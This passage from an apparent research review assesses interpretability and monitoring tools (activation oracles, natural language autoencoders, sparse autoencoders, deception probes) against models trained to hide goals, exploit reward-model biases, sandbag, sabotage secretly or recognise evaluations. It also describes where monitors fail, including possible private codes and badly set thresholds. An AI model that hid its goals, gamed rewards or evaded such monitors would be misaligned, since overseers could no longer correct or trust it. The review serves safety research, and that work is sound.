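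Zhong and colleagues then used the car-buying models to investigate why. They scored the importance of each fact with each tool and asked what explained the differences between scores. With relevance patching, more than half of the variation depended on whether the fact was part of the hidden rule. With the logit lens, almost half depended on which fact it was, and only about 2 per cent on whether the rule used it. Unlike the gradient methods, which picked up the facts the model was using, the logit lens mostly picked up the facts it was representing. A model has to represent a car's colour to read the description, whether or not colour affects its decision.

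The gains are small in absolute terms. With rules that used four facts, every method scored between about 57 and 61 per cent, not far above guessing. The scores were low largely because there were only ten examples, since a program that searched directly for matching decision trees did no better. An AI research agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the auditor and raised its score by only another point or two.

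More encouragingly for white-box methods, relevance patching helped most when there was little behaviour to observe. With three examples instead of ten, it added about 10 points, and this advantage shrank as examples were added. This matters because developers have no observed behaviour for truly dangerous inputs.

### Traces of the planting

All of these scores come from models in which researchers deliberately planted motives, usually through brief extra training on a single subject. That training may itself leave traces that an auditor can find.

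Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that narrow finetuning can leave obvious marks in a model's activations. They ran 33 model organisms, and the original model each came from, on the openings of 10,000 unrelated texts. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations over all the texts. For a model trained on false facts about baking, this difference translated into words such as "culinary". When they added the difference to a model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the reply turned to cake recipes.

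An AI agent with these results identified the general subject of the training for 91 per cent of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39 per cent, even with ten times as many questions. For finer details, the figures were 30 per cent and 1 per cent.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can do better by keeping a faint representation of cakes active all the time. When they removed this constant signal, the models got worse at predicting the cake documents, and two of the three they tested got better at predicting ordinary text. Broad training, the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot, left few traces or none. A goal that grew out of such training presumably wouldn't be detectable in the first five tokens of an unrelated web page.

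They recommend mixing plenty of unrelated text into the training data. When they mixed in an equal amount, their agents could no longer identify more than the general subject on average. Some models also learned the false facts less well.

Szablewski and colleagues tested whether this fix works and found that it often doesn't. They trained small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a fondness for Italian food or a habit of bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. For each quirk, they used seven training methods and adjusted them until the quirk appeared about equally often with each. Mixing in unrelated data made the quirk clearly harder for an activation oracle to find in two of eight comparisons, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

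The training method mattered a great deal, though not consistently. In one method, the researchers altered the data in one of the original model's own training stages instead of adding a stage at the end, which is closer to how a quirk might really arise. This method usually produced some of the least readable models. Distillation, in which a fresh model learns by imitating the answers of one that already has the quirk, made quirks even harder to find. Activation oracles found the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in directly trained models and 16.3 per cent of the time in distilled ones. This may be because the fresh model never sees the odd documents used to train the quirk into the model it imitates.

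Two models can therefore behave almost identically and still differ greatly in how easily a tool can read them. The quirks were trivial and the models had only about a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to large systems. But the experiment undermines any claim that a tool "finds hidden goals" when the claim is based on only one set of model organisms. Most of the better results also depended on comparing the model with its original version. Developers of a new system may have no clean version for comparison, particularly if the unwanted motive emerged gradually.

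### Damaged test models

Planted motives can also make tools look worse than they are. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note, argues that the field needs test models that are much more natural. Many released models have lost some of their ability to follow instructions.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, measured the damage in 80 of the Pando models. The quality of the models' ordinary conversation had fallen to about 86 per cent of the original model's, and an AI judge could pick out their written reasoning about 77 per cent of the time, where chance would be 50. They then retrained models on the same 80 rules with DPO, a method that uses pairs of better and worse answers, and most of the damage went away.

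After retraining, the logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most, so some of its poor results in Pando may be due to the models' reduced abilities. This is only a correlation, and it doesn't explain the other tools' poor results, since Wang and colleagues found no reliable link for most of them.

They also repeated some audits five times with everything unchanged. On a model that answers yes to any car from 2010 or earlier, the auditor found the right rule every time. On a model whose rule used fuel economy, interior and horsepower, it never found the rule and gave a different wrong answer on almost every run. The accuracy of its predictions ranged from 47 to 87 per cent. The most accurate answer relied partly on price, which the real rule ignores. A developer who judged that answer by its predictions would have thought it fairly good, but would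 have been wrong about what the model's decisions depended on.

For a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues trained a model to answer medical questions with three planted biases, favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients and low doses for Asian patients. They audited 163 versions of the model. Auditors without white-box tools did well mainly where the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. White-box tools helped with the race bias, but honesty steering made the age bias slightly harder to find. In models that had kept more of their original abilities, the race bias was easier to detect and the gender bias was, on some measures, harder. Making a test model more natural therefore doesn't consistently make its biases easier or harder to detect.

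Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data by default, which conflicts with Minder and colleagues' recommendation. The two teams were worried about different traces. Mixing can remove a trace from the activations, but the medical models had almost no such trace, and the added data left a new one in their written reasoning. After one kind of mixing, 11.1 per cent of the models' reasoning used bullet points, up from 1.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues prefer to move the finished model's weights partway back towards the original, which restored most of its abilities while keeping the bias.

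### Looking for what other models lack

The most favourable results for SAEs come from a method that compares a model with other models. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained one dictionary of features on four open models from different companies. To audit a fifth model, they use that shared dictionary to express as much of the model's activations as they can. They then train a small SAE on the remainder, which should contain anything peculiar to the new model.

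Wu and Che planted three objectives in Mistral and Qwen models of about 7 billion parameters: promoting an invented dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, defending Ptolemy's account of the planets, and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six test runs, the top-ranked leftover feature matched the planted objective. On Mistral, the best matching feature from an ordinary SAE ranked twelfth on average, and the best from a dictionary trained jointly on two models ranked ninth. When they suppressed the top six leftover features strongly enough, the planted behaviour fell from 100 per cent of answers to none.

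This is much better than the SAE results in AuditBench and Pando, but the task was easier. The audit's prompts drew out the planted behaviour every time, and the ranking compared those answers with answers to ordinary prompts. An auditor in that position already knows that the model keeps recommending a mousse and is looking for the mechanism responsible, whereas Haiku had to discover that there was anything to look for. Wu and Che acknowledge that their objectives were synthetic and that they didn't run the rival methods on Qwen.

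They also applied the method to Qwen2.5 without planting anything. The leftover features included a cluster about emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting public order ahead of individual rights. Suppressing it reduced the share of social-issue answers framed around law and order from 100 to 42 per cent. The features evidently affect how Qwen writes about politics, but because nobody planted them, there is no known answer against which to check whether they amount to a motive.

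Wu and Che point out that the method can also miss a motive that the reference models share. A fictional dessert stands out because no other model has learned about it. But companies commonly reward coding models for passing tests, so the reference models could all have acquired Model B's criterion. It would then be part of the shared dictionary, and an auditor looking through the leftovers wouldn't see it.

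## Tests of tools that put internal states into words

In AuditBench, SAE features about programming problems weren't enough for Claude Haiku 4.5 to recognise the hard-coding model. A tool that produced whole sentences might have helped more, because a feature label usually can't state a goal the way a sentence can. Researchers have built two kinds of tool that produce sentences: activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's activations, and natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe the activations without being asked a question.

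### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a copy of a language model with extra training that lets it take activations as part of its input. A researcher runs the target model on some text, records its activations, and puts them into the oracle's prompt beside a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?". In the version that Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, developed, the prompt has a placeholder for each recorded activation v. After the oracle's second layer, its own activation h at the placeholder becomes

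h + |h| × (v ÷ |v|)

where the bars stand for a vector's length. The oracle therefore receives the direction of the recorded activation, scaled to the size of its own.

Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples. Some questions were about instructions the target model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. The rest asked the oracle to predict the words just before or after the recorded activations. The researchers could check the oracles' answers because the correct ones were all in the text or in existing datasets. As with probes, nobody can write examples with known answers about a model's goals. Anyone who asks an oracle about a goal is therefore relying on its skill with other questions to carry over.

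It does carry over to some extent. The researchers tried the oracles on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Their oracle for Gemma 2 9B named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier white-box tool. However, the oracles had not been trained to express uncertainty, and they often guessed wrong.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) addresses this problem and two others. One is that oracles' answers are often too vague to be wrong. The other is that an oracle may work out the nearby text from the activations and answer from that, which tells an auditor nothing they couldn't have learned by reading the text. Better training questions made the answers more specific. Another remedy was asking the same question ten times and keeping the answer only if at least eight of the ten answers agreed. On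 the secret words, this raised accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 per cent, but it left the auditor without an answer in four cases out of five.

An oracle's answers can agree with each other and still be wrong if it makes the same mistake every time. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts even when the activations contain them. The wording of a question can also suggest an answer.

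### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA needs no questions and no marked answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May. It uses two modified copies of the target model. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short text, and the other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have carried information about it. Training has three steps:

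1. The researchers run the target model on ordinary text and record activations from one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the network.
2. For the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads each text up to the recorded point and summarises what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.
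3. In joint training, the verbaliser writes its own descriptions and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activations from them. The verbaliser earns more reward the smaller the error, while the reconstructor learns to make the error smaller. A penalty keeps the verbaliser close to the style it learned in the warm start.

The quantity that training minimises is

L = average of |h − AR(z)|²

where h is the original activation, z is the verbaliser's text and AR(z) is the activation that the reconstructor builds from it. To make results comparable, the researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

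FVE = 1 − L ÷ (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The FVE was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after joint training. An FVE of 0.7 means the squared error is 30 per cent of what it would be if the reconstructor always produced the average.

The missing 20 to 40 per cent might be unimportant, such as the exact wording of an earlier sentence, or it might include a motive. The FVE doesn't distinguish these cases, since a pattern that made up a tenth of the variation could be missing entirely from an NLA that scored 0.8. As with SAEs, leaving out something rarely active barely lowers the score.

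An NLA trained on one layer also misses information in other layers. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found six secret-keeping models whose secret word was easier to recover from earlier layers than from the layer their NLA was trained on. Giving the NLA 28 layers at once helped. NLAs also take a lot of compute, because the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for each activation it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so auditors have to choose which parts to examine.

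### What the descriptions get right

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks with known answers, such as inferring facts about a user. A grader answered using only the NLA's descriptions. Scores rose on every task during training, but some gains were small. For example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 per cent on a text classification task. A language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the scores show that the descriptions contain true information but not that they reveal anything hidden.

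Outside researchers Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) confirmed this much in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They trained NLAs for three open models. A separate model, given only an NLA's description, could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model has but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group and the period of a book. They worded each question in 32 ways, and with almost every wording, Qwen did better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a stronger model might not have needed the NLA.

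The secret-word models are a harder test, since the word never appears in the text and the verbaliser can't copy it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports results for twelve of these models, using verbalisers trained on the original models from which the twelve were derived. The descriptions named the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) instead gave the verbaliser the difference between each secret-keeping model's activations and the original's, and recovered the word for most of the models. However, the verbalisers could sometimes have guessed the word from the model's hints.

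Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the descriptions with SAE features and found strong agreement. The agreement is better evidence for a description's themes than for its details, because the features are usually broader than the claims they support.

The verbaliser and reconstructor might also develop a private code. The loss doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs without the warm start the text turned to gibberish while the FVE kept rising. To look for a subtler code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. These changes should have broken a code that depended on exact words or their order, but the FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training. Cutting the descriptions to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, as expected, because this removes information. *On the Monitorability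 of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) later tested two of the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. In the one for Gemma 3 12B, the reconstructor extracted more information from the descriptions than an outside reader could, which suggests some private convention. The one for Qwen2.5 7B showed no such sign.

### False claims about the text

NLA descriptions contain many false statements, a problem known as confabulation. For example, when Opus 4.6 was processing a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty, the NLA's description mentioned a historical source that the passage didn't name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract the claims from such descriptions and check them against the text. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and most of the false claims were related to the subject. Claims that recurred in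 the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes instead of relying on single statements.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. The researchers had some reason to hope it would fall, because deleting a true claim from a description usually made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, so training should have favoured true claims. But the difference was small and noisy.

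Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims and bad writing became more common in their own NLAs as reconstruction improved. In four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims either contradicted the text or had no support in it. For a text giving the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one NLA produced "Kristopher Ellis" and two other names. It had evidently detected that the text was revealing somebody's real name. Some of the unsupported claims may still be true, because a claim can correctly describe the model without having support in the text.

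Two teams have had some success in reducing confabulation. Lek and colleagues changed the reconstructor's task so that it models the whole range of activations that would fit a description, and unsupported claims then increased less during training. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded the verbaliser for claims that another model could verify. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Using it for a short phase at the end instead made the claims more accurate without much loss elsewhere.

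### Claims about the model's own thinking

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their tests of confabulation cover only claims about the input. A reader can check such a claim, for example that a passage names a historical source, by looking at the passage. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, NLA descriptions suggested that the model was privately reasoning about how to mislead a grader, but there is no record of the model's thoughts to check this against. Claims about the model's thinking might be more or less reliable than claims about the input.

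The reconstruction score doesn't help show whether a description of the model's purpose is true. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) imagine a description with two parts: that an activation occurs on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part alone may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation. If so, replacing the second part with a false account of the model's purpose would hardly change the score.

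Denamganaï proved a more general version of this point. Suppose the verbaliser for a coding model consistently swapped the phrases "doing what the user wants" and "passing the tests", and the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation. Anyone reading the descriptions would mistake Model B for Model A, but the reconstruction error would be the same as before, so no reconstruction score can rule out such a swap.

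The warm start makes such a neat swap unlikely, because it teaches the verbaliser to use words in their ordinary sense. But it also means the descriptions depend a good deal on what Claude imagined a language model would be thinking. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which other researchers gave an NLA a warm start on implausible claims. That NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, although a judge found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

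Denamganaï wrote a short true account of each of about 90 conversations, along with false versions that differed in one or two details, and had readers rank them. A score of 0 means a reader did no better than with a description of some other conversation, and 100 means it always ranked the true account first. A language model reading the NLA's descriptions scored 12 for Qwen and about 25 for Gemma. With the transcript, it scored between 92 and 100. Readers of the Qwen descriptions scored 58 to 74 when they only had to say which conversation a description came from. The descriptions lose the kind of detail an auditor would need to tell "the model wants to pass the tests" from "the model wants to know whether the tests pass."

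Intervention is a better check than reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited some descriptions, turned the edits into steering vectors and used these to change the model's behaviour. Such tests can show that a state affects behaviour, but Šekrst and Geld note that it may still be unclear whether the state is a belief, a reading of the instructions or a leaning towards a particular answer.

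### Whether Claude Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested

Anthropic's main use of NLAs has been to look for evaluation awareness that a model doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had a grader read the NLA's descriptions of them. If even one description referred to a test, the whole transcript counted as aware. Because nobody can observe what Opus believed, the researchers made three changes that ought to affect the belief and checked whether the measure moved with them:

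1. They compared transcripts from 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities, with transcripts of real use.
2. They steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness, using the difference between its activations on a prompt announcing a test and on a similar prompt without the announcement.
3. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests.

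The results matched the researchers' predictions. The measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4 per cent) of real work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Opus never mentioned a test in its own words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 16 per cent on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. On ordinary conversations from claude.ai, the rate was under 1 per cent. Steering towards awareness raised the measure on all six evaluations where the researchers tried it, and steering away lowered it. More realistic prompts never raised it, though some of the reductions were too small to distinguish from chance.

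The higher rates are hard to dismiss as noise, but those just above 5 per cent are less certain. If two of 50 transcripts are flagged, the true rate could be from about 0.5 to 14 per cent. Errors also add up, because one description in 50 is enough to count a transcript as aware. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, nearly 5 per cent of transcripts would be flagged by mistake. The measure can also miss awareness. It detected less than Opus expressed openly in a test where Opus could blackmail an engineer, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely fell near the relevant sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the measure only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes anything.

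The measure may also not detect a belief at all. Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to all three changes as a belief would. Some of the descriptions counted as aware only named the benchmark. Steering is open to a similar objection, because adding a "testing" direction to the activations should make an NLA mention testing even if it reports only concepts, not beliefs. The experiment is good evidence that Opus distinguished many tests from real use without saying so, but weaker evidence that it believed it was being watched.

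A model organism could provide the missing ground truth. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5 per cent of answers when the instructions didn't mention a test and in 94.3 per cent when they announced one. Neither activation oracles nor any of ten probes could reliably predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared, although the model was relying on fairly obvious cues. The researchers didn't test NLAs, so it is unknown how well an NLA would do against this kind of label.

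### An audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a version of the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit its reward model and hide that it was doing so. The model had learned of 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, from invented documents about an Oxford study. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting these biases.

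The auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of runs when it had an NLA but not the model's training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded in under 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, it got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found NLA descriptions that linked the behaviour to "known reward model biases". SAEs revealed features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive that connected them.

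This is one of the clearest cases of a tool finding a planted motive rather than a topic or a habit. But a failure to find a motive would be very weak evidence that there was none. A developer might start with odds of 9 to 1 that a model had no such motive. If an auditor that detects the motive 15 per cent of the time then found nothing, the odds would rise only to about 10.6 to 1, even if the auditor never gave false alarms.

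The auditor also had two advantages that it might lack with a real system. First, the researchers trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but not the reward model, and auditors of a new system wouldn't know which layer to choose. Second, the model had been trained on documents that described its motive in plain English. The NLA's own training data contained none of these documents, but the NLA started as a copy of that model. Auditors also had this second advantage with AuditBench's document-trained models.

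### The causes of ordinary behaviour

In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested the tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They looked for surprising answers to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find out what had caused those answers. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had probably misled it.

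They then showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Over 1,294 such questions about Gemma, neither NLAs nor activation oracles nor SAEs improved Claude's predictions. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, adding a tool changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but for the edits that did change behaviour, they stated the connection only 0.6 per cent of the time.

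This helps explain why the tools do better on planted motives. A secret word stands out in a description because it appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of an ordinary mistake is in the prompt, along with many things that had no effect, and a list of what the model was representing doesn't show which one caused the mistake.

Karvonen and colleagues also question how much NLAs have contributed to finding explanations. They took four published cases, including one where an NLA helped trace unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training data, and described only the behaviour to two older Claude models. Both models named the right cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. But an auditor still has to find out which guess is right, and in these cases the NLA helped direct that search.

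Researchers know the right answer to a few questions about a model's processing. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks it couldn't complete and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some NLA descriptions of the invented passages included phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that Qwen represented the information as fake. Such phrases appeared only about 1 per cent of the time on honest transcripts. However, the results varied widely between NLAs trained in the same way.

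They also tested whether an NLA could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The scores stopped improving early in training, and better versions of the NLA didn't raise them. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. But in two other models, Denamganaï found that a simple linear probe could tell from the activations whether a hint had caused the answer, while the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint and a reader could infer little from them about its influence. In those models, at least, the information was in the activations, and most of it was lost when the NLA put them into words.

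## Tests of detectors for deception and cheating

The linear probe that detected the effect of misleading hints, which the NLA descriptions had missed, is a much simpler tool than an NLA. It produces a single number for one question that researchers choose in advance, such as whether a model is lying. This takes almost no extra computation, so a developer could run a probe, but not an NLA, on everything a model does.

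### How a linear probe works

Building a probe takes four steps:

1. Collect labelled activations. Researchers run the model on examples they already know to be honest or deceptive, and record an activation vector x for each.
2. Fit a weight vector w and a bias b. The probe's score is s = w · x + b, which means multiplying each number in x by its own weight, adding up the results and then adding b. The usual method, logistic regression, turns the score into a probability, p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ), and adjusts w and b to bring p close to 1 for deceptive examples and 0 for honest ones.
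3. Score new activations with the same w and b, often averaging over the words of an answer.
4. Set a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. A common choice is the score that only 1 per cent of ordinary answers exceed.

Suppose activations consisted of only two numbers, and fitting gave w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. The activation (1.5, 0.5) would score 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, a probability of 0.88. The activation (0.5, 1) would score 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, a probability of 0.38. With a score threshold of 1, only (1.5, 0.5) would raise an alarm.

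A probe uses whatever separates the two sets of examples, which may not be deception. If the lies in the training data happened to be shorter than the honest answers, the probe might simply measure length. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to avoid such shortcuts in a 2025 probe that many later studies build on. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model processes the same factual sentence twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The training data leave out the last five tokens, so a sentence might stop at "The blue whale is the", before anyone could tell whether it was true. Only the instruction differs, so the probe must rely on something the instruction changed. Natarajan and colleagues take this to be the intent to deceive. It could also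 be just the idea of deception, which only one of the instructions mentions.

Apollo reported AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as detecting whether a simulated trader was hiding its use of inside information. The AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random lie a higher score than a random honest answer, so guessing scores 0.5. Apollo also reported that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of lies with 1 per cent false alarms. When researchers at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the work, they found that the released code had set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of whole answers. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that the probe caught 73.2 per cent of lies on a role-playing test when the threshold was set as Apollo had described. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a detector with an excellent AUROC can still miss many lies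 once a threshold is set.

### Goodfire's monitors for reward hacking

A coding agent can game its tests without stating a falsehood, so developers also want probes that detect cheating. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) studied Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, three of the most capable open models. The researchers found reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of runs on three common benchmarks for agents. They counted behaviour such as reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution, so some cases were less blatant than editing a test file.

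They looked for an internal signal of hacking with a method even simpler than logistic regression. Using simple artificial code examples, they calculated

w = (average activation when hacking) − (average activation when not hacking)

To find out what this direction represented, they searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. These included one about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests and another about an AI that cheated at an image task by hiding information it would need later. Goodfire reports that its probes detect reward hacking that chain-of-thought monitors miss, and work well outside their training data. It suggests using them to pause a run while the model is cheating, or to find broken tasks that reward cheating and fix them before training continues.

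Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The internet passages are also about cheating by somebody else, which suggests that the direction represents the concept of cheating. The models evidently represent that concept while they cheat, so it is a reasonable basis for a monitor. But a good monitor also must not flag Model A, which tries to do what the user asked, when it notices that it could edit the test file and doesn't. Model A might well represent the concept of cheating then too.

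### One probe for every kind of lie

Natarajan and colleagues tested Apollo's method on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, using ten sets of honest and deceptive answers. The average AUROC was 0.689. On one set of questions from the MASK honesty test, the AUROC was 0.374, which is worse than guessing and means the probe tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

They then trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer explained only 2.7 per cent. The best single probe raised the average AUROC to 0.721. Choosing the best instructions for each set raised it to 0.797, but they made that choice after seeing the results, so some of the gain may be luck.

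Probes trained and tested on the same kind of deception scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore contain a strong signal for almost every kind of deception, but the signal differs between kinds. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) also found multiple signals. They repeatedly identified a direction that encoded deception, removed it and looked for another, finding about 20 directions in one small model and nearly 100 in larger ones. Their probes were no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on larger reasoning models.

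EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026 and found that a probe can fail badly on unfamiliar lies. It later ran five of its linear probes on a broad collection of deception tests. Each probe did very well on at least one test but ranked lies as more honest than truths on at least one other. The group's best text-only entry had an average AUROC of 0.926, and adding information from the model's internals raised this only to 0.945.

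Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which kind of deception worries them and choose a probe for it. This makes sense for a company worried about, say, a sales assistant that exaggerates, but it is less useful to a developer who doesn't know what a model's hidden motive might be and so can't predict which lies it would tell.

### Lies about hidden goals

Most of these tests use models that researchers have instructed to lie. Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to lie about something specific. One assumes that its user is a woman and chooses feminine word forms when it translates the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. Its chain of thought states that the user is a woman, which is evidence that the denial is a lie. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence of this kind for most earlier model organisms, including those in AuditBench.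 Those models may have learned to give a false answer without believing otherwise.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified. Guessing would score 0.5. The Apollo probe's median fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on trained ones. A probe that read the activations as the model answered "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but the researchers had kept only lies that the chain of thought revealed, which gave it an advantage. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support a claim such as "we are 95 per cent sure that this model doesn't believe it has goal G".

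Four months later, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research group FAR.AI, reported much better results on the same kinds of model. The researchers trained probes on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, and some of the probes combined information from several layers and many tokens. In most of the training lies, the model contradicts something stated earlier in the conversation. The researchers then asked the models with hidden goals whether they had a particular goal, sometimes the real one and sometimes not. The models denied both, so the same words could be a lie from one model and the truth from another. After each denial, the researchers asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

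The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that hid a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that deliberately did badly at maths.

Part of the disagreement with Cooney and colleagues comes from how performance was measured. Their Apollo probe had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models even though its balanced accuracy was near chance, so it ranked lies above honest answers fairly well but its threshold was in the wrong place. The new probes were also trained on far more varied data. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues got equally good results without reading activations, by comparing how likely the model was to answer "Yes" and "No" to the question about truthfulness. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for their main probe, so the experiment doesn't show that detecting lies in these models requires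 reading activations.

In the same study, the evidence for probes was stronger when agents secretly sabotaged their work. Researchers gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, also told them to carry out a hidden side task. On SHADE-Arena, a set of such tests, the strongest probe had an AUROC of 0.987 and the strongest text monitor 0.977. The gap was wider with thresholds set at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The best probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model then flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than Kimi K3 did by reading the agent's actions.

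Hollinsworth and colleagues hid the agent's reasoning from the text monitors because they expect future models' written reasoning may stop being informative. A monitor that could read the agent's reasoning might have done better. They also set each threshold using the test data, which a developer couldn't do with a new system. On another set of tests, the probe needed a follow-up question that mentioned "a hidden side task", because vaguer questions caused too many false alarms in long runs.

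### Uncertain labels

All of these scores depend on researchers correctly labelling which answers are lies. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples by asking models a question neutrally, asking it again under pressure, and looking for contradictions. When a stronger model reviewed the candidate lies, it changed about a quarter of the labels. A contradiction is not always a lie, since a model may, for example, change its answer at random rather than to please the user.

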